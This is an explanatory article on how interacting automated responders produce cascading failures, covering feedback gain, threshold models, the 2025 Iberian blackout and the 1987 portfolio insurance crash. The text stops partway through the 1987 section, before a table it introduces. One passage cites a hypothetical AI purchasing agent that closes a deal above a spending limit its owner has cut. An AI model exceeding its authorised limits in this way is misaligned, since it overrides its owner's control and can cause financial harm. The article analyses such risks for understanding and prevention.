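# Instability and cascading failures among interacting automated response systems

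## What automated responders are and how one sets off another

An automated response system is a device or program that takes an action when a measurement meets some condition, without a person deciding each time. Such systems disconnect power stations when the voltage leaves its normal range, sell shares when a price falls and close out loans when the collateral loses value. Most work well most of the time, but trouble can arise when many act on the same measurement and their actions change it. One response can then trigger the next, and a small disturbance can end in a blackout or a market collapse even though no single system has broken.

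Engineers, physicists and economists have worked on versions of this problem for decades, and AI safety researchers took it up more recently. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists "destabilising dynamics" among seven risk factors for groups of AI agents, meaning AI systems that act with some independence and adapt to one another.

### Responders, thresholds and shared signals

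An automated responder is a system that takes a preset or learned action when a reading meets its condition. The level of the reading at which it acts is its trigger threshold. For a household thermostat, the reading is the room temperature, the threshold might be 19 °C, and the action is switching on the heating. A stop-loss order works the same way in a market. An investor who bought a share at $100 instructs a broker's computer to sell if the price falls to $95, and the computer then does so without further input from the investor.

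A shared signal is a reading that several responders use and that their actions change. Suppose a room has a heater that runs whenever the temperature is below 21 °C and an air conditioner that runs whenever it is above 20 °C. Either setting is reasonable in a room with only one machine. Between 20 and 21 °C both machines run, and they can work against each other all day though neither is faulty. For stop-loss orders, the shared signal is the price. A sale at $95 may push the price down to $94 and trigger another investor's order.

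The owners of these responders need not know of each other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes AI agents from unrelated organisations that act independently on a market price or a reputation score, so that each agent's action affects what the next one reads. An organisation could vet its own agents carefully and still be harmed in this way. The mechanism is plausible, but the experiments the report cites here are about a different problem, malicious content passing between agents.

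### Damping and amplifying feedback

Feedback occurs when the output of a system becomes part of its input. It can damp a disturbance or amplify it. A thermostat damps a drop in temperature because it switches the heating on when the room gets cold and off again once the heating has warmed the room. A stop-loss order amplifies a drop in price because it triggers a sale when the price falls, and the sale makes the price fall further.

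Whether a response amplifies or damps a movement depends on the trigger as well as the action. An order to sell when the price *rises* to $110 pushes the price down, as a stop-loss order does, but it damps the movement because it pushes against the rise that triggered it. Markets contain both sorts of order, along with programs that buy after a fall, so a fall reinforces itself only if the amplifying responses outweigh the damping ones.

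Feedback gain is the average amount of further response that one unit of response sets off. If $1 million of automatic selling lowers the price far enough to trigger, on average, another $500,000 of automatic selling, the gain is 0.5. Buyers lower the gain because their purchases hold up the price and keep some sell orders from triggering. The gain also depends on how many thresholds lie just below the current price, so it can change within an hour.

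### How large the total response becomes

Call the size of the first response x and the gain g. The first response sets off further responses of total size gx. Those set off g times as much again, g²x, and so on:

T = x + gx + g²x + g³x + …

To find the total T, multiply every term by g. The result, gT = gx + g²x + g³x + …, is the same list without its first term. Subtracting it from T leaves T − gT = x, and therefore

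T = x/(1 − g).

The step is valid only when g is below 1, because only then do the later terms shrink towards zero. The total rises more steeply as g approaches 1. Raising the gain from 0.5 to 0.6 takes the total from 2x to 2.5x, while raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 takes the total from 10x to 100x. A disturbance that a system withstood last year can therefore be ruinous this year, after a rise in gain that seemed too small to be worth measuring.

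Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, apply the same sum to price changes that trigger other price changes. They call the gain g the "branching ratio". Each external change triggers g/(1 − g) others on average, so triggered changes make up a share g of all changes, or nine in ten at a gain of 0.9.

At a gain of exactly 1, every round is as large as the one before and the sum grows without limit. Above 1, every round is larger. No real chain goes on for ever, so something must bring the gain back down. The responders may run out of things to do, as when every investor with a stop-loss order has already sold. Buyers may arrive in force. A built-in limit may stop the process, or a person may step in. (Chance matters too. These are averages, and Filimonov and Sornette note that a chain starting from a single event may die out early even when the gain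 is above 1.)

Two pricing programs on Amazon provide an unusually clear example. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen found a textbook on flies for sale there at more than $1.7 million, as he describes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which the AI Incident Database reprints. Two sellers had listed new copies. Once a day the first seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the second seller's, to be slightly cheaper. Some hours later the second seller's program set its price at 1.270589 times the first's. Eisen guessed that the second seller did not own the book and wanted a margin large enough to buy a copy if an order came in.

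Both rules make sense when the rival's price doesn't change, but together they had a gain of 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.27 per round. The higher price reached $23.7 million before someone apparently noticed, and the next day the first seller's price was $106.23. Any multiplier below about 1.0017 in the second program would have kept the gain under 1 and prevented the climb.

Measuring the gain is much harder when the rules are hidden and the participants number in the thousands. Filimonov and Sornette tried it on futures contracts on the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies. They fitted a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which the rate of events at any moment is a background rate plus a contribution from each past event:

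λ(t) = μ + Σ h(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is the rate of events from outside, tᵢ are the times of earlier events, and the function h describes how much an event raises the rate of new ones after a given delay. The area under h is the gain. The estimated gain was around 0.3 in 1998–2000 and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. By the formula, the market's total response to an outside event rose from about 1.4 times the event's size to between 3.3 and 5 times.

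Those figures are disputed. Hardiman and Bouchaud (2014), in *Branching ratio approximation for the self-exciting Hawkes process*, used a different estimator and concluded that the best-fitting model has a gain of 1, both recently and in the past. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) had already identified five main sources of bias in such estimates, most of them upward. The most troublesome arises when the background rate drifts over time, because the drift produces clusters of events that a model with a constant background counts as triggering. Filimonov and Sornette thought their own figures were probably too low, since their windows of 10 to 30 minutes cut off older influences. The idea of gain is sound, but its exact value for the stock market is not known. These estimates also cover price changes of every origin, including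 human trading, so they are at best a rough guide to how automated responders affect each other.

### Telling a cascade from a common shock or a malfunction

A cascade is a chain in which responses trigger further responses. In a power grid, for example, the failure of a few elements can make others fail. A common shock is an outside event that sets off many responders at once, without any of them triggering another. For example, some buildings have valves that shut off the gas when the ground shakes. A strong earthquake closes a great many of these valves within seconds, but each valve responds to the shaking, not to the other valves.

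*Resilience* (2026) makes the same distinction between a shock from outside and a failure that grows from within. In both cases the damage jumps once the shock passes a critical size, so a sudden collapse is not evidence of a cascade.

If the reading would have crossed the later responders' thresholds even without the earlier responses, the event was a common shock rather than a cascade. To determine this, investigators need a record of what each responder read and when it acted, plus an estimate of how far each action moved the signal. The same records also reveal malfunctions. A gas valve that closes on a still day, for example, has departed from its own rule, and testing that valve alone will show the fault. In a pure cascade, every responder passes such a test. A malfunction can also start a cascade, in which case the faulty device supplies x, and the gain determines whether the damage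 stays near x or grows to ten times as much.

Totals are a poor substitute for such records, as Mori (2026) found with company defaults in *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts*. Defaults come in waves, either because one company's failure causes others or because a bad economy hurts them all. Mori had only yearly counts, from 1920 to 2023, for companies rated by Moody's. A model with a common economic factor and no contagion fitted these counts better than either of two contagion models alone. Once the model let economic conditions vary from year to year, adding contagion in which each default raised the risk to other companies a little more substantially improved the fit for riskier companies. The effect of a second kind of contagion, which reaches full strength after a single default, was hard to distinguish from that of a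 changing economy. Yearly counts can therefore contain some evidence that defaults caused one another, but they may not reveal it even when it happened.

Marcaccioli, Bouchaud and Benzaquen (2021), in *Exogenous and Endogenous Price Jumps Belong to Different Dynamical Classes*, matched five years of minute-by-minute prices for 300 New York stocks against a database of news. Of 106,680 clusters of abnormal price jumps, only 1,073 began close to a relevant news item. The jumps near news came abruptly, and the volatility (the size of price swings) after them faded quickly. Before the other jumps, volatility had been building for as long as 75 minutes, and it took longer to settle afterwards. One would expect this second pattern if small price movements were setting off larger ones.

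The pattern is much less reliable for a single event. Given one jump of each type, the method of Marcaccioli and colleagues identifies the news-driven one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some of the jumps without news may also have had a cause that the database missed. The sample excludes every episode in which more than 30 of the stocks jumped together, to avoid economy-wide news, but this also removes any market-wide crash. *Riding Wavelets* (Aubrun, Morel and colleagues, 2024) does examine stocks that jump within the same minute, and argues that a significant fraction of these joint jumps come from contagion. If this is right, near-simultaneous action is weaker evidence for a common shock than it seems, because fast responders can complete a whole chain of reactions within a minute.

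Many real events have both outside and internal causes. *Toward a Geopolitical Crisis Observatory* (2026) uses the term "exo-critical" for an outside shock that strikes a system already primed to amplify it. In the formula, the shock sets x and the state of the system sets 1/(1 − g). Filimonov and Sornette compared two steep falls in American share prices in 2010. On 27 April, prices dropped after a rating agency downgraded Greek and Portuguese debt, and the estimated gain stayed in its usual range. On 6 May, the day of the flash crash, the estimated gain rose from about 0.72 to 0.95. Given the doubts about such estimates, the contrast between the two days is probably more reliable than either number.

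### Why delay and speed matter

Delay can turn damping feedback into a growing oscillation. A responder that measures the gap between a level and its target, then corrects the whole gap, reaches the target in one step when it acts alone. Suppose three identical responders read the same level, and each acts before it can detect the others' corrections. If the level is 1 unit too low, each adds 1 unit, and the level ends 2 units too high. Each then removes 2 units, leaving the level 4 units too low, and the next round leaves it 8 units too high. In general, if N responders each correct a fraction c of the gap, every round multiplies the gap by 1 − Nc. The gap shrinks only while Nc is between 0 and 2, so testing one responder alone (N = 1) can miss the instability that appears when several act together.

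Out-of-date readings also cause errors within a single transaction. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical purchasing agent authorized to spend $20,000. Its owner cuts the limit to $10,000 during negotiations, but the agent checked its authority only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit.

Speed determines who or what can end the chain, although it does not enter the formula for the total response. At the textbook sellers' gain of 1.27, a price takes about 51 rounds to climb from $135 to $23.7 million. At one round a day, that is seven weeks, during which somebody is likely to look at the page, but at one round a second it is less than a minute. Hammond and colleagues point out that competition pushes trading firms towards programs much faster than the people who oversee them. Reid and colleagues expect the time to intervene to disappear in the same way when agents on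 both sides of a deal act at machine speed. They suggest remedies including a waiting period before transactions become final and hard limits on how often an agent may act, though they concede that choosing the limits is difficult.

Differences in how fast responders react can matter as much as how fast they are overall. If a market's sellers react within milliseconds but its buyers need several minutes, the gain may exceed 1 over the first few seconds even though it is well below 1 over an hour. Prices would then plunge and recover, and an average over the day would show nothing alarming.

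A system can have high gain, stale readings and too little time to intervene even if no single responder is defective. Recorded blackouts, crashes and false alarms involved these conditions to different degrees, and an outside shock or human error may have been the main cause of some. The question in studying these events is under what conditions responders that are each sensible alone fail together.

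## Threshold models and the Iberian blackout of 2025

The gain depends on how many thresholds lie near the current reading, so the distribution of thresholds across a group can matter more than any single threshold. Two groups with almost identical members can behave in opposite ways, and the clearest demonstration of this concerns people rather than machines.

### Granovetter's crowd

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagined a crowd in which each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. He treated it as the point at which the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. A cautious person has a high threshold, and a troublemaker has a threshold of zero.

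Suppose 100 people have the thresholds 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. That makes one rioter, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Two rioters are enough for the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still break a window, but nobody would join. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet someone who saw only the outcomes would conclude that the two crowds contained very different people.

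This crowd is unusually fragile because each person brings in exactly one more. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited the model and found that a little randomness in what individuals do makes the outcome less sensitive to such small changes. In the second crowd, for example, two people have a threshold of 2, and either could join on impulse when there is only one rioter, which would restart the chain. Likewise, a gap in the thresholds does not reliably stop a cascade among machines whose settings drift or whose sensors are noisy.

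Granovetter also considered changes in the whole distribution of thresholds. Take a crowd of 100 whose thresholds follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 25 and a standard deviation, or typical spread, of σ. Let Φ(z) be the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations from its mean. When r people are rioting, the number of people willing to riot is 100 × Φ((r − 25)/σ). The riot stops growing when the two numbers are equal:

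r = 100 × Φ((r − 25)/σ)

With σ = 12, about two people have thresholds at or below zero and start the riot. One or two more join, and the riot levels off at about 4 people. With σ = 13, about three people start the riot, and it grows until everyone has joined. Solving the equation gives a changeover at σ ≈ 12.2, where the riot only just levels off, at about 6 people. The average threshold is 25 in every case, so nobody could predict the outcome from the average alone.

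### Gain as a count of nearby thresholds

The bell-curve crowd illustrates a general rule. Suppose one response moves the shared signal by an amount a, and near the current level s there are ρ(s) thresholds per unit of signal. A movement of a then carries the signal past about a × ρ(s) thresholds, and each of these produces one new response. The gain is therefore

g = a × ρ(s).

For example, suppose each stop-loss order lowers a share's price by 2 cents when it executes, and there are 30 such orders for every dollar of price. The gain is 0.02 × 30 = 0.6, so a chain of sales dies out. If there are 80 orders per dollar at slightly lower prices, perhaps just under a round number, the gain there is 1.6. Each order still has the same effect on the price, but a fall that reaches this lower range will keep triggering more sales.

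In Granovetter's crowds, each new rioter raises the count by one, so a = 1 and the gain equals the density of thresholds. The gain is exactly 1 in the evenly spaced crowd. In the bell-curve crowd with σ = 12, it is about 0.72 where the riot levels off. It is about 3.3 near the mean threshold of 25, which would make growth explosive, but the riot stops before reaching that point. Increasing σ to 12.2 raises the density at the stopping point to 1, so the riot no longer stops there and continues into the dense part of the curve.

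In real systems, the rule must give larger responses more weight than smaller ones. The term a is the net change in the signal, after any damping response that acts before the next responder does. Both factors are hard to observe from outside, although data from the crypto crash of October 2025 allow an estimate for one market.

Whether varied settings are safer than similar ones depends on where the signal starts. In the bell-curve crowd, the riot starts far below most people's thresholds, and more variety moves some of those thresholds down to that starting level. If the signal has already reached the edge of a dense cluster of thresholds, more variety thins the cluster and lowers the gain. An engineer who randomizes settings without knowing the signal's usual level could make a cascade more likely.

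### Components that share a load

In *A Loading-Dependent Model of Probabilistic Cascading Failure*, Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2005) applied similar reasoning to large blackouts. Protective equipment disconnects a power line or transformer whose load exceeds a limit, and the power it carried shifts to other parts of the grid, which may then exceed their own limits.

The model has n identical components. Each starts with a random load, equally likely to be anywhere between a minimum Lmin and a maximum Lmax. An initial disturbance adds the same amount to every load, and any component above its limit fails. Each failure adds an amount P to the load of every other component, so more may fail in the next round. The process ends when a round has no failures.

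The model becomes simpler after a change of units that makes the starting loads run from 0 to 1, with failure at 1. In these units each failure adds

p = P/(Lmax − Lmin)

to the other loads, and the initial disturbance adds d. A component that starts at 0.9 has a margin of 0.1, which acts as its threshold. There are n margins spread evenly over a range of length 1, so their density is n. One failure moves every load by p, and the density rule gives a gain of np.

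Take n = 1,000 and d = 0.001, so that the disturbance itself causes one failure on average. With p = 0.0005 the gain is 0.5, and the average total is 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 failures. To find how often larger failures occur, one can use the formula that Dobson and colleagues derived for the probability of exactly r failures, which holds as long as d + rp is no more than 1:

P(r) = C(n, r) × d × (d + rp)^(r−1) × (1 − d − rp)^(n−r)

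C(n, r) is the number of ways to choose r components out of n. At p = 0.0005, the chance that 100 or more components fail is below one in a billion.

With p = 0.001 the gain is 1. The average total rises from 2 to about 39, but almost no disturbance causes a total near that average. Slightly more than half cause one failure or none, while about 7.5% cause 100 or more, and some of these take down the entire system. Ten disturbances in a row would each cause fewer than 100 failures nearly half the time, so a record of harmless incidents is weak evidence about whether a grid has reached a gain of 1.

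At a gain of 1, the probability of an outage also falls slowly as its size increases. An outage of 200 components is roughly a third as likely as one of 100, whereas at a gain of 0.5 it would be many thousands of times less likely. Statisticians call this slow decline a power-law tail. Dobson, Carreras and Newman (2004), in *A criticality approach to monitoring cascading failure risk and failure propagation*, cite evidence that more detailed power-system models also have a critical loading, and consider the tail consistent with North American blackout data.

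The definition of p suggests how an ordinary grid might reach that point. If demand grows until even the least-used components are heavily loaded, Lmin rises towards Lmax. Halving the range between them doubles p, as in the example's step from 0.0005 to 0.001. This can happen without any component becoming weaker or any change in P, the load that each failure passes on.

Dobson and colleagues acknowledge that their loading model ignores the time between failures and the variety of real equipment. The model also assumes that every failure adds the same load to every surviving component, regardless of how much the failed one was carrying. Lehmann and Bernasconi (2009) criticized this simplification in *Stochastic Load-Redistribution Model for Cascading Failure Propagation*. They let the added loads vary and depend on the failed component's load, which is more realistic because a busy line shifts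 more load onto others when it fails than a nearly idle one does.

### When each responder has only a few neighbours

Everyone in Granovetter's crowd can see everyone else. In 2002 the network scientist Duncan Watts studied a network in which each member reacts only to its neighbours, the members it is linked to. As Dobson and colleagues summarize his model, a member fails when a large enough fraction of its neighbours has failed.

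Suppose that fraction is 20%. A member with four neighbours fails when one of them does, because one in four is 25%, but a member with ten neighbours withstands a single failure, which is only 10%. Large cascades therefore need a moderate number of links. Failures can't spread between the separate pieces of a network with too few links, and in a network with too many, members have too many healthy neighbours for a single failure to bring them down.

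Watts found that networks are more vulnerable to large cascades when their members' thresholds vary more. Much as in the bell-curve crowd, some members then have very low thresholds and fail easily. More variation in the number of links per member has the opposite effect. A link is then more likely to lead to a well-connected member, for which one failed neighbour is a small fraction of the total, so many chains stop there. This protection depends on members reacting to the fraction of their neighbours that have failed. If a fixed number of failures is enough to bring a member down, having more neighbours makes it more likely to fail.

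### Critical points, jumps and hysteresis

As a system's gain rises towards 1, it recovers from disturbances more slowly, even before it collapses. At a gain of 0.5, a disturbance shrinks to less than 1% of its size in 7 rounds. At 0.9 it takes 44 rounds, and at 0.99 it takes 459. Because disturbances last longer, each reading resembles the previous one more closely, and the swings widen as new disturbances add to what remains of old ones. If every round multiplies the existing deviation by the gain g and adds a random shock, the variance is proportional to 1/(1 − g²), which is about 1.3 at a gain of 0.5 and about 50 at 0.99.

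Early-warning statistics measure these two signs, the resemblance between successive readings and the size of the swings. They could in principle show that a system is slowly approaching a critical point, where the gain reaches 1, even if the individual thresholds are unknown. Researchers have tried them on data from the crypto crash of October 2025.

Such statistics are much less useful when a sudden push moves a system from one stable state to another. The equation for the bell-curve crowd with σ = 12 has three solutions, at about 4, 8.6 and 100 rioters. The crowd can stay at 4 or at 100 indefinitely, and 8.6 is the dividing line. If a scuffle raises the number from 4 to 8, the extra rioters drift away, but if it raises the number to 9, the riot grows to 100. Before the scuffle the gain was steady at 0.72, so there was no trend for a statistic to detect. The economist Thomas Schelling worked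 on related models at about the same time, and *Notes for a history of the critical mass model* describes the possibility of several equilibria as his primary finding.

Systems with two stable states can also show hysteresis, which means that reversing a change does not reverse its effect. If σ stays at 12 and rioters go home when fewer others are rioting than their thresholds require, a provocation that lowers the mean threshold from 25 to 24.5 eliminates the calm state, and everybody riots. Raising the mean back to 25 does not end the riot, because each person now sees 99 others taking part. The riot ends only when the mean passes about 75. An operator who quickly undoes the last small change may therefore fail to stop a collapse, because the conditions that end it can be very far from those that started it.

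Protective devices also make early warning harder, because a relay (an automatic switch that disconnects equipment when a reading passes its threshold) has no effect on the grid until it acts. Ordinary fluctuations in voltage may show that voltage control is weakening, but they do not show that relays will disconnect equipment if the voltage rises a few more kilovolts.

### The blackout of 28 April 2025

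At 12:33 on 28 April 2025 the power grids of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed, leaving more than 50 million people without electricity. In March 2026 a panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report, *28 April 2025 Blackout*. According to the report, this was the first blackout in continental Europe in which power plants disconnected in a cascade as the voltage rose. Most earlier research on cascading failure had dealt with overloaded lines.

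In an alternating-current grid, reactive power is power that flows back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing any net work. Engineers measure it in megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr). Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the local voltage, and equipment that absorbs it lowers the voltage. A long high-voltage line supplies reactive power when it is lightly loaded and absorbs it when it is heavily loaded. Grid operators keep the voltage down by using power plants and large coils called shunt reactors to absorb reactive power.

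The Spanish grid's condition had worsened in the half-hour before the collapse. Power and voltage oscillated in two episodes, and operators in Spain and France damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. This also raised the voltage, because more lines were each carrying less power. Operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, which lower voltage, when the voltage dipped during the oscillations. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, a detailed account of the final report, says that voltages had settled below 420 kilovolts (kV) by 12:32, on a network designed for 400 kV.

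The final sequence took less than 90 seconds. The times and quantities below come from Power Magazine and ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the panel's briefing.

| Time | Event | Generation lost |
|---|---|---|
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:48 | Large renewable plants reduce their output | about 500 MW |
| Same period | Smaller wind and solar units reduce output or disconnect | about 208 MW |
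| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects wind and solar plants | 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Two substations near Badajoz disconnect solar plants | 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants disconnect in five provinces | 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe | |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect | |
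| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects, and the grid collapses | |

### Why each disconnection raised the voltage

When the Spanish plants disconnected, the grid lost power, but the voltage also rose for everything still connected nearby, because the plants had been absorbing reactive power as well as producing electricity. Just before the Granada transformer disconnected, the plants behind it were supplying 355 MW and absorbing 165 MVAr, according to *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), an engineering analysis that draws on the panel's reports.

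Even the earlier reductions in output had this effect. Spanish rules required renewable plants to run at a fixed power factor, so each plant absorbed reactive power in constant proportion to its output, whatever the voltage. At a typical setting the proportion is about 0.2, so Albustami and Taha estimate that the 500 MW reduction removed about 100 MVAr of absorption. As the voltage rose, the grid needed plants to absorb more reactive power. Plants that control voltage would have done so, but those at a fixed power factor absorbed less because they were producing less.

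Rooftop solar systems probably added to the voltage rise. Data from two solar equipment manufacturers show that small systems were disconnecting as the transmission voltage climbed. Homes and businesses then drew more power from the main grid, which changed the flows and left some transmission lines more lightly loaded. The panel lists this among the causes of the voltage increase, though nobody was monitoring most of these systems at the time.

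In the density rule's terms, the shared signal was the voltage, the responders were overvoltage relays, and *a* was the rise in voltage after each disconnection. The relays responded to high voltage because it can damage equipment, but each disconnection they triggered raised the voltage further.

### Where the relays' thresholds lay

Spanish rules allowed the 400 kV network to run at up to 435 kV on occasion, whereas the limit in Portugal was 420 kV. Plants in Spain had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on when they entered service. The margin between the highest permitted grid voltage and the voltage above which a plant could disconnect was therefore at most 5 kV, and for some plants it was zero. EPRI (2025), an American power-research institute, put the usual disconnection setting for wind and solar plants on the 400 kV network at about 1.11 times the nominal voltage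 for one second, or 444 kV. Many thresholds lay in a narrow band just above the range in which the grid was allowed to operate.

The panel found that some relays had thresholds set too low, so they would disconnect plants at voltages the rules required the plants to withstand. It also found relays that acted instantly, without the delay that lets a brief spike pass. These relays resemble the few people with very low thresholds in the crowd whose thresholds follow a bell curve. They have a disproportionate effect because they act early and move the signal towards the range where most thresholds lie.

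Relays also did not necessarily measure the voltage that grid operators were watching, so a relay could be about to act while operators saw an acceptable voltage. At the moment of the Granada disconnection, the 400 kV side of the network stood at 417.9 kV, within even the stricter Portuguese limit. The overvoltage was on the lower-voltage side of the transformer. Adjusting a transformer's ratio typically takes 30 seconds or more. Albustami and Taha explain that when the transmission voltage rises quickly, a ratio that suited an earlier, lower voltage will bring the plant side closer to its threshold.

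### Why nothing stopped it

Several damping responses existed, but they were too weak or too slow. About 58% of Spain's shunt reactor capacity was in service at 12:32. Operators had to switch on the rest by hand and had no time to decide and act. The panel concluded that in the last 38 seconds only automatic voltage control by generators and certain electronic devices could have limited the voltage rise.

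Conventional power plants should have provided much of the voltage control. Several of them met their required level of reactive power less than 75% of the time, and the rules neither specified how quickly they had to respond nor penalized poor performance. EPRI reports that the number of plants scheduled to control voltage on the day of the blackout was the lowest of 2025, after one became unavailable the night before and nobody replaced it.

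The emergency systems worked as designed and still failed. They disconnect customers when the grid's frequency falls, which is the correct response to a shortage of generation. But disconnecting customers lightens the load on the lines, and lightly loaded lines raise the voltage. A Spanish government inquiry considered that these systems may have made the surge worse, according to Enlit World, a trade publication. (The same inquiry placed much of the responsibility on the Spanish grid operator, which disputes the findings and points to improper disconnections by power plants.)

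The panel attributed the blackout to a combination of factors, including the oscillations, gaps in voltage control, rapid reductions in output and the disconnection of generators. Its simulations indicate that a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Greater inertia, the resistance to changes in frequency that heavy spinning generators provide, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe. This is evidence against one popular explanation, that the grid failed simply because it had too few spinning machines, although such machines can also help to control voltage.

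Most of the panel's recommendations on voltage would reduce one of the two factors in the gain. Voltage control by renewable plants and automatic switching of shunt reactors would reduce a, the effect of each disconnection on the voltage. Keeping the Spanish network below 420 kV and correcting the relay settings would reduce ρ by leaving fewer thresholds near the grid's normal operating voltages.

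### Where the simple models fail to fit

The loading model would treat the blackout as a sequence of rounds. In the table, the second group of disconnections was about twice the size of the first (727 MW against 355 MW), and the third was 1.3 times the size of the second. Both ratios are above 1, but they are not reliable estimates of the gain, because the panel could not establish the cause of most of the later disconnections, according to T&D World's *The Iberian Outage*. Missing data was part of the problem. When the panel published its first report in October 2025, it still lacked some of the data it needed from Spanish companies, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*.

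The timing also suggests that more than one process was involved. Nineteen seconds passed between the disconnections at Granada and Badajoz. Relays of this kind act within about a second, so the Badajoz relays should have acted almost at once if the loss of the Granada plants had been enough to push them past their thresholds. Something else, perhaps the loss of rooftop solar or further changes in output, probably raised the voltage in the meantime. The third group followed the second within about two seconds, which is much closer to what a chain of relays would produce.

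The sequence began with plants changing their output, not with a relay. These changes accounted for the first 500 MW, and apparently no threshold had been crossed. They acted on the rest of the grid as an outside disturbance, raising the voltage in many places much like a common shock. The evidence therefore fits a mixed event, in which a disturbance raised the voltage and disconnections then amplified the rise. The simple models can represent this as a large d followed by a high gain, but they cannot determine how much of the damage each caused.

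The loading model also ignores location. In it, one failure affects all other components equally, while in a real grid the loss of a plant strongly affects its electrical neighbours and has little effect hundreds of kilometres away. No plant in Portugal had disconnected before 12:33:18. Watts's model includes neighbours, but its members react to the fraction of their neighbours that has failed, whereas a relay reacts to voltage. A single figure for the gain would average over areas where it was far above 1 and areas where it was close to zero.

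In the last few seconds, Spain and Portugal fell out of step with the rest of Europe, then the lines to France disconnected and the frequency collapsed. From that point, other devices, with thresholds on signals other than voltage, drove the failure. A model with one signal and one type of load can at best describe the voltage cascade, and cannot explain how it became a total blackout.

The blackout resembled the models' hysteresis, but because a disconnected plant stays disconnected until someone restarts it. Returning the voltage to its earlier level would not have brought the plants back. In Granovetter's model, by contrast, the rioters go home without intervention once conditions have changed enough. The collapse took under 90 seconds, but Portugal's grid was not fully restored until after midnight, and Spain's not until about 4 a.m. Engineers had to rebuild the grid in separate areas,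 and several of those attempts failed.

Albustami and Taha propose a method that applies the density rule to each relay individually, without assuming that all components are alike. For each possible disconnection j and each relay i, they calculate how far j would raise the voltage at i and divide this by i's remaining margin. If losing one plant raises the voltage at another by 3 kV and the second plant's margin is 2 kV, the ratio is 1.5 and the second plant's relay will act, provided the rise outlasts its delay. The number of relays with a ratio of 1 or more is the number of further disconnections that j would cause directly.

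In simulations, including one of a 2,000-node grid that reproduced the Iberian mechanism, the method flagged every event that led to a second disconnection within the relays' reaction time. It never classed a plant as safe that then disconnected within that time. These results are encouraging, but the settings in the simulated grids were known. On 28 April, many of the real settings differed from the rules, and the small solar systems were largely invisible to the operators. Where such data is missing, the method reports that it cannot certify the plant as safe, which might have been the result for a large share of the plants on a grid like Spain's in April 2025.

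## Portfolio insurance and the crash of October 1987

In October 1987, responders in the American stock market amplified a fall in prices, much as the Spanish relays amplified a rise in voltage. Pension funds and other large investors had adopted portfolio insurance, a rule for selling as prices fell, and their sales lowered prices further, which triggered more sales. On Monday 19 October the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, fell 22.6%, compared with 12.8% on the worst day of the 1929 crash.

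The insured funds sold heavily that week. Economists still disagree about whether their selling caused most of the fall or only added to one that would have happened anyway.

### A rule that imitates a put option

A put option is a contract that lets its owner sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date. A fund that owns shares and a put on them limits its losses but still profits if prices rise. Portfolio insurance aims at the same result without a put. The fund cuts its exposure to shares as they fall and restores it as they rise, using a formula for valuing options to decide the amounts.

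Most insurers did this with index futures, contracts whose value follows an index such as the S&P 500. A fund that has sold futures gains on them when the index falls, which offsets part of the loss on its shares. Futures were quicker and cheaper to trade than hundreds of separate stocks.

Take a fund with $100 million of shares that wants the protection of a one-year put with a strike 5% below today's price. Ignoring interest and dividends, the fraction of its shares that it should leave exposed to the market is

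h = Φ((ln(S/K) + σ²/2)/σ).

Here S is the index, K is the strike, σ is the volatility expected over the year, and Φ is the bell-curve function used for Granovetter's crowd. With S = 100, K = 95 and σ = 0.16, h is 0.66, so the fund first sells futures against 34% of its shares. If the index quickly falls 5%, h drops to 0.53, and the fund must sell futures against another 12%. After a 10% fall, h is 0.40, and the fund has sold futures against 26% of its shares, or about $24 million, on top of the initial 34%. If prices recover, it buys the futures back. If volatility is as expected, selling low and buying high in this way costs about $4 million over the year, which is the theoretical price of the put.

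The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), usually called the Brady Commission after its chairman, Nicholas Brady, investigated the crash for President Reagan. It found that a typical model required sales of more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall, much as in the example. Such rules covered between $60 billion and $90 billion of shares, more than four times as much as at the start of the year.

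Unlike a real put, which pays out even if the price drops sharply overnight, portfolio insurance requires the fund to find buyers as prices fall. Rubinstein (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and the Market Crash*, noted that every such program depends on low trading costs and continuous prices, and argued that the crash undermined both.

### The week of the crash

The decline began on Wednesday 14 October, when the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected. Interest rates rose in response. The same morning, members of a congressional committee announced legislation to end tax benefits that helped finance corporate takeovers. Share prices fell, and portfolio insurers began selling futures.

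Index arbitrage carried this selling into the share market. An index future and the shares in the index are nearly the same investment, so their prices should stay close. When the insurers' selling pushed futures prices below share prices, arbitrageurs bought the cheap futures and sold the matching basket of shares, keeping the difference. Each trade supported the futures price and lowered share prices. In one hour on Wednesday, arbitrage accounted for almost a quarter of the volume on the New York Stock Exchange while the Dow dropped 45 points. The Brady Commission regarded arbitrage as the channel for the selling, not its main cause.

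The commission's figures show how the insurers' sales grew. The fourth column gives the insurers' share of identified futures sales, excluding sales by market makers (dealers who stand ready to buy and sell).

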